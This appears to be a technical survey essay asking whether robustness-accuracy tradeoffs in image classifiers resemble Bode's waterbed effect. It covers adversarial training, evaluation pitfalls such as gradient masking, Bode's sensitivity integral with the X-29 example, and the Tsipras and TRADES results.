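# Are There Waterbed Effects in Neural Network Robustness?

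## The question and the terms it needs

The term "waterbed effect" comes from control engineering. Making a feedback system such as an autopilot less sensitive to disturbances at some frequencies makes it more sensitive at others, much as pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. Hendrik Bode worked out this tradeoff in the 1940s. In neural networks, changes to an image too small for a person to notice can cause a confident misclassification, and researchers have spent more than a decade making networks more robust to such changes. Doing so usually makes the network worse in some other way. It is an open question whether this is unavoidable and whether the tradeoff follows any rule like Bode's.

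One example uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on these pictures to withstand small changes to every pixel, and released it. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the released network on pictures with simulated fog. Averaged over five thicknesses of fog, it classified 72.7% of them correctly, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary network. In the thickest fog, the figures were 44.2% and 76.6%. But on shot noise, the graininess of a photograph taken in poor light, the released network did much better than the ordinary one, with 82.8% against 59.3%.

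The hardened network's lower accuracy on foggy pictures is only partly due to fog. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, made much the same comparison and also reported accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 87.3% for the hardened network and 96.3% for the ordinary one. The hardened network was therefore already about 9 points behind without fog, and fog widened the gap to about 17.

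### Inputs, changes and their size

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so x has 3,072 entries. The entries range either from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1.

An attacker adds a change δ to an input x. If the classifier then gives a wrong answer, x + δ is an adversarial example. The threat model is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. This set has to be limited, because replacing a cat with a truck would not reveal a flaw in the classifier. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that researchers typically choose the set so that the true label stays the same. Researchers also usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights.

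Most threat models are balls, which contain every change whose size is at most some radius ε. The size depends on the norm. Suppose a change adds 3 to one colour value, subtracts 4 from another and leaves the rest alone. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 3 + 4 = 7. Its ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) = 5. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 4. The change therefore belongs to the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4 but not to the ℓ1 ball of radius 6.

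With two altered values the three norms hardly differ. With 3,072 they come far apart, as two changes on the scale from 0 to 1 show:

| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual radii for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The faint change to every value is inside the ℓ∞ ball but well outside the ℓ2 ball, and the reverse is true of the single bright dot. Neither ball contains the other, so resistance to one kind of change does not guarantee resistance to the other.

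Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under every attack tried within a threat model. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an input unchanged.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs, so it measures how steep the function can get. Suppose the correct class scores m higher than its nearest rival, and this margin, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant K. A change of size s to the input can then reduce the margin by at most K × s, so no change smaller than m/K can alter the answer. If m is 1 and K is 4, the classifier is safe against every change smaller than 0.25. Both K and the size of a change depend on the norm.

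### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each input instead. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem, where S is the threat model and E the average over the data:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

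The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. One training step deals with them in turn.

To attack, the algorithm starts from a random point in the ball around x and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each colour value should move to make the loss grow. It then moves every value a fixed distance α in that direction, and pulls back any value that has left the ball:

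$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here Π is the projection that does the pulling back, and the whole procedure is projected gradient ascent. The literature mostly calls it PGD, for projected gradient descent on the negative loss. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. If a colour value of 100 has a random start of 103, and raising it always raises the loss, the first two steps take it to 105 and 107. The third takes it to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, and the remaining four steps leave it there.

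The algorithm now trains on the altered picture, x + δ. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that point and moves the weights a small step against it. Then it takes the next batch of pictures and attacks again, since the old changes are no longer the worst ones for the new weights. With seven attack steps per weight update, this takes about eight times the computation of an ordinary training step.

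Danskin's theorem guarantees that following the gradient at the true worst change reduces the worst-case loss, but only for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the evidence that the method works is empirical. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training. The resulting network had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy against a 20-step attack was 45.8%.

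### How far to trust a robust accuracy

The 45.8% figure depends on the attack as well as the network. The same network scored 56.1% against a single gradient step and 50.0% against seven steps. Finding the true figure means checking every change in the ball, a problem that Croce and colleagues describe as NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack gives only an upper bound on that figure, because a better attack might fool the network on more pictures. Certification methods prove a lower bound, often a very loose one.

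The gap between the bound and the true value can be very large when a defence distorts or hides the gradient that attackers follow, which is called gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, explain that masking weakens optimisation-based attacks but leaves the network open to stronger or better-tailored ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists several causes: operations that have no usable gradient, randomness in the network or its input, and long chains of repeated evaluation in which the gradient explodes or vanishes. Masking was once very common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the nine defences they examined from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on it.

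Masking can be as simple as multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000. Every answer stays the same, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the probability of the correct class now rounds to 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to 0, so gradient ascent has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence with this fault. Its robust accuracy was 79.7% under a gradient attack on the usual loss, but only 40.2% under a fuller set of attacks. Dividing the scores by a constant made the original kind of attack far more effective.

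Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't have to tune. Two are versions of projected gradient ascent that adjust their own step size. One of these uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss that rescaling cannot affect. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients, so masking gradients does not stop it. A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. On 49 published networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and lower by more than 10 points in 13 cases.

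This matters for the waterbed question because gradient masking can make a network seem to gain robustness without losing anything in return. One of the 49 networks had 92.8% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which fell to 26.9% under AutoAttack. Both original figures were far better than those for Mądry and colleagues' network, and would have wrongly suggested that accuracy and robustness need not conflict much.

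RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on this battery. Croce and colleagues fixed the datasets and the radii, and they excluded networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because no standard attack measures those reliably. They also accept outside attacks that beat AutoAttack. RobustBench's figures are the best shared measure the field has, but *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes some weaknesses. Results at a single radius don't show how defences perform at others. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 radius, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Standard benchmarks also leave out sparse changes, the kind that ℓ1 measures. They can therefore miss a loss of robustness outside the tested ball. Checklists for spotting masked gradients can miss problems too,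 because some cases of masking do not display the usual symptoms, as Popovic and colleagues showed.

### Three claims under one name

"Waterbed effect" can mean any case where a gain in robustness in one place necessarily brings a loss in another. The fog figures alone are consistent with at least three explanations for the loss, which have very different consequences for building a better network.

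The boldest claim is that there is a conservation law, an equality that fixes some total whatever the design or training method. Changing either could then move robustness around but not increase it. The best support would be a proof that identifies the conserved quantity for a stated class of networks. Weaker support would come from measuring the same total across networks trained in very different ways and finding that it stays the same. A single network with a different total would refute the claim. Clean and robust accuracy have both risen, so any conserved quantity must be a less familiar one. In 2017 the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 hardened networks in four RobustBench rankings. The most robust of these for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, the latter measured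 against a stronger attack than in 2017.

A limit is weaker. It is an inequality that no design can break, but it has no effect until a system comes close to it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved one for an artificial dataset in which the only feature that an attacker cannot overturn matches the label 95% of the time. If a classifier's clean error rate is r, its robust accuracy is at most 19r. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be no more than 19%, and at 96% no more than 76%. At 95% the bound is also 95%, which is no restriction. A limit is compatible with the joint improvement seen since 2017, because a network far from the limit can improve on both measures. The case for a limit requires a proof, along with some reason to think that real data resemble the data the proof assumes and that real networks are near the limit.

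Or the loss may be a side effect of one training method that another might avoid. Evidence for this would be two networks with equal robust accuracy under the same strong attacks, one of which loses less elsewhere. A persistent average loss could come from either a limit or a side effect. Bunzel found that hardened networks trail ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture by 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, depending on the dataset and threat model, but all the hardened networks came from some form of adversarial training, so they may share its faults. Two of them beat their ordinary counterparts by 0.4 points each, but this is weak evidence because one baseline had a related but different architecture and the other used an older training recipe.

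Yin and colleagues reported 95% accuracy in fog for a network trained on a varied mixture of image transformations, so fog itself does not limit networks to 73%. But they did not train that network to resist attacks, and it remains to be shown whether one network can both resist attacks and be accurate in fog.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, describe the drop in accuracy that comes with robustness as a classic "waterbed effect" between precision and robustness, like those in optimal control. Their mathematics supports a looser claim than Bode's. They show that, for small input changes of ℓ2 size ε, the worst shift in a network's internal representation is roughly ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that measures sensitivity to the input. Adversarial training in effect adds a penalty on that sensitivity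 to the ordinary loss. Adding a penalty can never lower the best attainable ordinary loss on the training data, so some tension is built in, but this argument doesn't establish how large the drop in accuracy must be or that any total stays constant. They also found that adversarial training can help on a different task. When they retrained only the last layer of CIFAR-10 networks to read photographed house numbers, the adversarially trained network reached 58.3% and the ordinary one 36.6%.

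## Bode's sensitivity integral and fragility in control theory, since 1945

Terzi and colleagues compared their finding to the waterbed effect, a theorem about feedback, which is the use of a system's output to correct its input. Bode, an American engineer, published it in 1945 in a book on feedback amplifiers. The theorem also applies to autopilots and satellites, and later researchers have tried to extend it to living cells and communication networks.

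### A feedback loop and its sensitivity

An autopilot that holds an aircraft's nose level is a simple feedback loop. A sensor measures the pitch, a controller compares it with the pitch the pilot wants, and an actuator moves a control surface to reduce the difference. Engineers call the object being controlled the plant, which here is the aircraft.

Suppose a gust would tilt the aircraft by d with the autopilot off and by y with it on. The controller and the plant together turn the tilt y into a correction of −Ly, where L is the loop transfer function, the product of the controller's response and the plant's. So y = d − Ly, which gives y = d/(1 + L). The factor S = 1/(1 + L) is the sensitivity function. If L is 9, the autopilot cuts the tilt to a tenth of d.

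L takes a different value at each frequency ω of the disturbance, measured in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s). Each value is a complex number because it represents delay as well as size. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the aircraft the same way as the gust, and L is then negative. If L = −0.5, then S = 2 and the autopilot doubles the disturbance.

One example is the loop L(s) = 9/(s + 1)², where s = jω and j = √−1. It cuts very slow disturbances to a tenth of their size but amplifies those faster than about 2.3 rad/s, by up to 1.8 times. Raising the 9 to 99 cuts very slow disturbances to a hundredth but increases the worst amplification to 5.1 times.

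In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy found the same pattern in a controller for a satellite's reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the satellite. The largest value of |S| was 1.34 at half the standard bandwidth, 1.92 at the standard bandwidth, and 3.29 at one and a half times the standard. Higher bandwidths suppressed slow friction better but did worse between 1 and 2 rad/s. For several satellites, the engineers improved performance by lowering the gain, even though the original design met the usual stability requirements.

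### The integral and its proof

Bode's theorem makes this tradeoff exact:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

The pᵢ are the unstable poles of L, the points with positive real part at which L(s) becomes infinite. Without feedback, a small deviation in an aircraft with an unstable pole at p grows like e^{pt}. The logarithm is negative where the loop shrinks disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If L has no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero, so the two areas cancel exactly. Bode proved the result for stable loops, and Ruth and colleagues credit Freudenberg with extending it to unstable loops in 1985.

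*Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Frazzoli, 2011) gives a short version of the proof for students, using complex analysis. It lets s be any complex number and considers ln S(s) in the right half-plane, where the real part of s is positive. Cauchy's theorem states that the integral of a function around a closed path is zero if the function has no singularities on or inside the path. The path runs up the imaginary axis from −jR to jR and returns along a semicircle of radius R through the right half-plane. As R grows, the integral along the imaginary axis approaches 2j times Bode's integral. Bode's integral is therefore zero if there are no singularities inside the path and the semicircle contributes nothing in the limit.

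Bode's integral assumes linearity and time invariance, which are needed even to define the sensitivity function S(s). A linear loop whose properties stay the same over time turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, so a single factor S describes the loop's effect at each frequency. Other loops can mix frequencies, and then no such factor exists.

The closed loop also has to be stable, which means that S has no poles in the right half-plane. If L is stable too, S has no zeros there, so ln S has no singularities inside the path.

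The last assumption, that L has relative degree greater than one, makes the integral over the semicircle vanish as its radius R grows. The relative degree n is the degree of L's denominator minus that of its numerator. For large s, L(s) behaves like a/sⁿ, so ln S is close to −a/sⁿ. Its size is about a/Rⁿ on the semicircle, which has length πR, so the integral is at most about πa/Rⁿ⁻¹. This goes to zero if n is greater than one.

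If n is one, the arc's contribution does not vanish, and for a stable loop the integral is −πa/2. For example, the loop L(s) = 9/(s + 1) has sensitivity (s + 1)/(s + 10), whose magnitude is below 1 at every frequency, so this loop has no waterbed effect. Feedback alone does not create the effect, which appears once the response falls off fast enough at high frequencies. This happens whenever the plant and the controller each have some lag. The proof also assumes that L is a ratio of polynomials. *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* (2022) extends the result to transfer functions with fractional powers of s and shows that the integral can be lower for these.

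For an unstable loop, the proof needs one more step. S is zero at each unstable pole p of L, so ln S has a singularity there. Multiplying S by (s + p)/(s − p) removes the zero. This factor has magnitude 1 on the imaginary axis, so it does not change the integrand in Bode's integral. On the semicircle, its logarithm is about 2p/s, which shrinks only as fast as the arc lengthens. Its contribution therefore does not vanish, and each unstable pole adds πp to the integral's value.

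### The X-29 and the available bandwidth

In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) called the integral a conservation law. He named the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. He thought his colleagues relied too much on design software that hid where the dirt went.

The integral runs over infinitely many frequencies, so a designer could in theory reduce sensitivity over a finite band and spread the resulting amplification as thinly as desired over the rest. Stein (2003) replied that even slight amplification requires precise control of L over a very wide band. To amplify by a constant 1%, a loop must hold |1 + L| at 0.99 throughout that band. Real hardware isn't that predictable at high frequencies, because structures bend, actuators lag and computers sample at limited rates. Stein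 called the highest frequency at which a loop still behaves as designed its available bandwidth, Ωₐ, and nearly all of the reduction and amplification has to occur below it.

His main example was the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some subsonic speeds it had an unstable pole at 6 rad/s, which means that a small pitch error doubled about every 0.12 seconds without control. Stein assumed the most favourable simple shape for |S|. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the limit of good performance. It then stays flat at a peak M up to Ωₐ, and is 1 beyond that. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

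$$\Omega_1(\ln M - 1) + (\Omega_a - \Omega_1)\ln M = \pi p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M = \exp\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right)$$

With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 rad/s, the exponent is 21.85/40 and the peak is about 1.73.

Military specifications required two safety margins. A gain margin of 6 dB means that the loop stays stable if its gain doubles, and a phase margin of 45 degrees means that it tolerates an extra lag of an eighth of a cycle. A sensitivity peak of 2.00 or less guarantees the gain margin, and a peak of 1.31 or less guarantees the phase margin. At a peak of 1.73, the X-29 was guaranteed the gain margin but only 34 degrees of phase margin, and the best that Stein got from a realisable version of his curve was 35 degrees. Several teams had spent years looking for a controller that met the specification, but the aircraft eventually flew under a relaxed one.

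The peak depends heavily on the available bandwidth. With the same pole and the same Ω₁, the formula gives:

| Available bandwidth (rad/s) | Peak sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.98 |
| 40 | 1.73 |
| 80 | 1.31 |
| 160 | 1.15 |
| 400 | 1.06 |
| 4,000 | 1.005 |

The integral is 6π in every row. At 4,000 rad/s the conservation law still holds exactly, but the loop amplifies no disturbance by more than about half a percent. The law forces large amplification only when the usable band is narrow.

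Most of the X-29's difficulty also came from its instability. For a stable aircraft with the same two bandwidths, the formula gives a peak of exp(3/40), or 1.08. The waterbed effect alone, where a reduction at some frequencies exactly balances an increase at others, would have caused the designers little difficulty.

Stein used the same reasoning to explain why short sticks are hard to balance on a hand. A stick's unstable pole is √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity and ℓ is the stick's length, so a shorter stick falls faster. He estimated a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second. If the person keeps sensitivity even across that band, the sensitivity is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. Flying the X-29 by hand would have been like balancing a stick about 30 centimetres long.

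NASA has since found an error in Stein's account of the X-29, though not in the integral. Stein attributed the aircraft's available bandwidth of 40 rad/s to fuselage bending and the computer's sampling rate, and he held that available bandwidth depends only on hardware. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* re-examined the X-29 using detailed models. The bending modes began at about 70 rad/s, and the sampling rate was high enough not to matter. The main hardware limit was an actuator with a pole at about 20 rad/s. In one model, the basic loop had an available bandwidth of about 25 rad/s. Adding the sensor and filters reduced it to 16, and adding lead compensation, a part of the control law that offsets lag, raised it to 40. Stein's figure was therefore about right, but it depended partly on the control law.

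A designer can evidently widen the band to some extent, but this did not change Bode's integral. Grauer computed it numerically for all three versions of the loop and got 9.5872 each time, which is π times that model's unstable pole of 3.0517.

Stein's formula predicts the peak less reliably. In the two most unstable of the six X-29 models, with poles near 5.1 rad/s, the peaks were 2.7 and 2.0, but the formula with Stein's bandwidths gives about 1.6. For the X-59, an estimate based on its hardware also underestimated the peaks, although the aircraft's gain and phase margins were acceptable. Grauer concluded that the calculation is good for insight but too imprecise for design.

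### Systems that are robust yet fragile

Around 1999 the control theorist John Doyle began looking for similar tradeoffs outside control engineering. Carlson and Doyle argued in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that systems tuned to withstand expected hazards become very sensitive to unexpected ones. Their model is a forest on a 32 × 32 grid. Each square holds a tree or is empty, and a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the average share of the grid still covered by trees after one spark.

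If trees grow at random, the yield peaks at a moderate density, because in a dense forest a single fire can spread almost everywhere. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can plant far more densely, with firebreaks concentrated in the dangerous areas. Carlson and Doyle got yields above 0.9 this way. But the designed forest is sensitive to changes that hardly affect a random one. A single tree in a firebreak lets fire through to the next block, and if sparks start to land elsewhere, they hit large blocks with little protection.

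The model has no conserved quantity. *Some results on a class of functional optimization problems* (2018) describes a version in which the designer divides a budget of protection, fixed only by assumption, among regions to minimise expected damage. Suppose that a fire's damage is 1 divided by the protection in its region, that there are 4 units of protection, and that region A has 90% of the fires and region B has 10%. The best split is 3 units for A and 1 for B, which gives an expected damage of 0.40, compared with 0.50 for an even split. If the two regions' fire rates swap, expected damage is 0.93 under the specialised plan and still 0.50 under the even split. Specialising therefore reduces expected damage by 0.10 if the fire rates stay the same and increases it by 0.43 if they swap, so the gain and the loss do not offset each other.

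Carlson and Doyle acknowledged how simple their model was. They wrote that a designer can protect against design flaws by giving up some yield, so the fragility is partly a choice. They extended the idea to power grids, the internet and living things by analogy. They also proposed that the sizes of fires or failures in such systems follow a power law, but *Re-inventing Willis* points out that they derived this by assuming other power laws.

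Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, returned to Bode's integral and defined fragility at a given frequency as log|S|. They worked through a small feedback loop of a kind common in engineering and probably in cells. Its output settles at the right level even if its main gain varies a hundredfold. Raising the gain makes the loop recover faster from a disturbance but oscillate more. They called net fragility, the integral of log|S|, a conserved quantity because it is zero for every value of the gain, which is a theorem for this loop. They added in a note that in relatively rare cases the equality becomes an inequality, with net fragility at or above zero.

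Csete and Doyle's claims about whole organisms go much further. One example is the immune system, which protects the body from parasites but can attack the body itself when its regulation fails. This protection does bring a new weakness, but nobody has measured log|S| for an immune system or shown that the harm from autoimmune disease must equal the benefit of fighting infection. Csete and Doyle wrote only that such tradeoffs "presumably" constrain evolution.

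Chandra, Buzi and Doyle (2011), in *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency*, made the biological case far more exact. In glycolysis, cells break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. The first steps use up ATP before later steps produce more. Cells regulate glycolysis by feedback, since high ATP levels slow the first enzyme.

In their model, q is the amount of ATP that the process must invest, k is the rate of the later reactions, h is the strength of the feedback and a is how strongly ATP speeds up the first reaction. If a cell's demand for ATP changes, its ATP level settles away from the target by 1/(h − a) times the change. Stronger feedback makes this error smaller. But in the simplest version of the model, the process is stable only if h − a is less than k/q, so the error must be more than q/k times the change in demand. With k = 3 and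 q = 1, for example, it must be more than a third of the change. When h − a reaches k/q, the cell's ATP level begins to oscillate. A cell can lower the limit on the error by making more of the later enzymes, but this takes energy and materials.

This result could be a quirk of one simple kind of feedback, so Chandra and colleagues also derived a bound for any linear controller, however complex. Because the cell has to spend ATP before it gains any, a stronger first reaction at first lowers the ATP level. Mathematically, this gives the plant a zero in the right half-plane, at z = k/q. A weighted form of Bode's integral applies to such plants, and Ruth and colleagues give the general version. With one unstable pole at p, it is

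$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,\frac{z}{z^2+\omega^2}\,d\omega \;\ge\; \ln\left|\frac{z+p}{z-p}\right|$$

Frequencies well above z contribute little to this integral, so a controller cannot satisfy it by moving amplification there. Because the weights add up to 1, the peak of |S| must be at least |(z + p)/(z − p)|. With a = 1 and q = 1, the peak is at least 1.55 for k = 3 and at least 2.41 for k = 1. The chemistry in this model sets the available bandwidth, whereas Stein had to estimate the X-29's from its hardware.

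The inequality is a theorem about linear loops. Its application to yeast depends on how well the model describes glycolysis, since z and p come from assumptions about the enzymes. Chandra and colleagues tested one prediction by growing yeast in ethanol, which lowers the amounts of some of these enzymes, and then switching it to glucose. Levels of a related molecule fluctuated in some of these cells but eventually settled in all of them, and they did not fluctuate in cells grown on glucose. This result agrees with the model, but the experiment did not measure the integral.

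### Versions based on information

Bode's proof works only for linear systems, and most real systems, including neural networks, are nonlinear. Since the 2000s, several researchers have replaced the proof's complex analysis with information theory, which measures how uncertain a signal is and how much one signal reveals about another. These measures do not require a sensitivity function.

Martins and Dahleh (2008), in *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels*, proved that causal feedback, which responds only to the past and present, cannot reduce the differential entropy that outside disturbances put into a loop. Differential entropy measures the randomness of continuous signals. *Sensitivity analysis of networked control systems via an information theoretic approach*, by Okano, Ishii and Hara, derives generalisations of Bode's formula for loops with nonlinear elements. *Sensitivity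 Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems* (2018) uses a similar approach to derive lower bounds that remain usable when a signal's statistics change over time and the usual integrals are undefined.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007) also used information theory to study controllers that receive advance notice of a disturbance, as an aircraft might from a sensor that detects gusts ahead. If the signals' statistics settle down over time, the resulting limit differs from Bode's only by a constant, the rate at which the advance notice supplies information. Such a controller can therefore do better than Bode's integral allows, but by at most that rate.

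In *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, Martins and Dahleh (2005) considered a loop whose measurements travel through a channel of limited capacity. Stabilising the plant uses some of that capacity, and only the rest can help reject disturbances. For example, if a plant has one unstable state that doubles at every time step, stabilising it takes one bit per step, so a channel of three bits per step leaves two for rejecting disturbances.

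Most of these theorems are inequalities, or limits in the terminology used above for neural networks. A poorly designed loop can perform worse than these limits require, so improving it in one place need not cause an equal loss in another.

### Why Bode's result is a conservation law

Bode's integral is stricter because it is an equality. Under its assumptions, the plant determines the total, which is the same for every stabilising controller that has no unstable poles of its own. Unstable poles in the controller can raise the total. No controller can lower it, so engineers who want a smaller total have to change the plant, for example by moving an aircraft's centre of gravity forward to make it less unstable.

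Bode's integral limits performance in practice because a controller can act only over a finite band of frequencies. The controller has to amplify disturbances at some frequencies, and those where amplification would do no harm are mostly outside that band. A conservation law for neural networks would need a similar fixed total and a reason why training could not move the losses to input changes that never occur in practice.

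## Does the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness? The debate since 2018

In a feedback loop, the plant sets the lowest possible total of Bode's integral. A classifier's closest counterpart to the plant is its data. If a dataset makes it impossible for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, no network design or training method can change that. Tsipras and colleagues constructed such a dataset in 2018, and researchers have debated ever since whether photographs resemble it.

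### A dataset on which accuracy costs robustness

Each example in their dataset has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. For high accuracy when p is 0.95, a classifier should rely on the average and mostly ignore x₁.

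Now let an attacker change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example. The attacker cannot change the sign of x₁, because that would take a change of at least 1.

By the theorem, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) against this attacker. The proof uses the classifier's error rates on clean examples, A when x₁ is right and B when x₁ is wrong, each averaged over the two labels. The clean error, pA + (1 − p)B, is at most δ.

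After the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class. With probability p, x₁ still points to the right one. Such an altered example has the same distribution as a clean example of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier assigns those clean examples to the opposite class except in a share B of cases, so it gets the altered example right with probability B. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong too, and the altered example looks like a clean, typical member of the opposite class. The classifier gets it right with probability A. Since p is at least ½,

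$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B + pA\big] \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, this is the bound of 19δ given earlier, and each extra point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers it by 19 points. A classifier that followed x₁ on a random fifth of examples and the average on the rest would come very close to 99% clean and 19% robust accuracy, the most the bound allows, so the bound is nearly tight. It is an upper limit rather than a conservation law, since a poor classifier can score badly on both measures.

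More data does not help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier that knows the whole distribution. Adversarial training does not cause the tradeoff either. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a standard linear method, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy on this dataset, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. Giving up the weak features is the right decision here if attacks are likely.

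They also looked for the same pattern in real data. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε, much as the model predicts. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of deep networks fell from 92.2% with ordinary training to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% as the ℓ∞ radius used in training rose to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. However, a side effect of adversarial training could produce the same decline. And on MNIST with a small ℓ2 radius, the adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (99.41% against 99.31%).

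### TRADES and the boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, accepted that the two goals conflict and designed a training method, TRADES, to control the balance between them. They began by splitting robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, close enough for an attacker to push them across. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%, which add up to a robust error of 54.2%. The robust error always equals this sum, but the sum is not fixed, so both parts can fall together.

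Zhang and colleagues gave their own example of a conflict between accuracy and robustness. They divided the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length ε and gave neighbouring pieces opposite labels. A classifier that matches the labels exactly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

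TRADES trains a network f to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second compares the network's output on the altered input with its output on the original, regardless of the label, so it pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Standard adversarial training uses a single term that compares the output on the altered input with the label. In TRADES, a larger λ favours accuracy over robustness. In the example with alternating pieces, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the labels, and a very small one to the classifier that always outputs +1.

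On CIFAR-10, with a mid-sized network and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255), Zhang and colleagues got these results:

| Weight on robustness, 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

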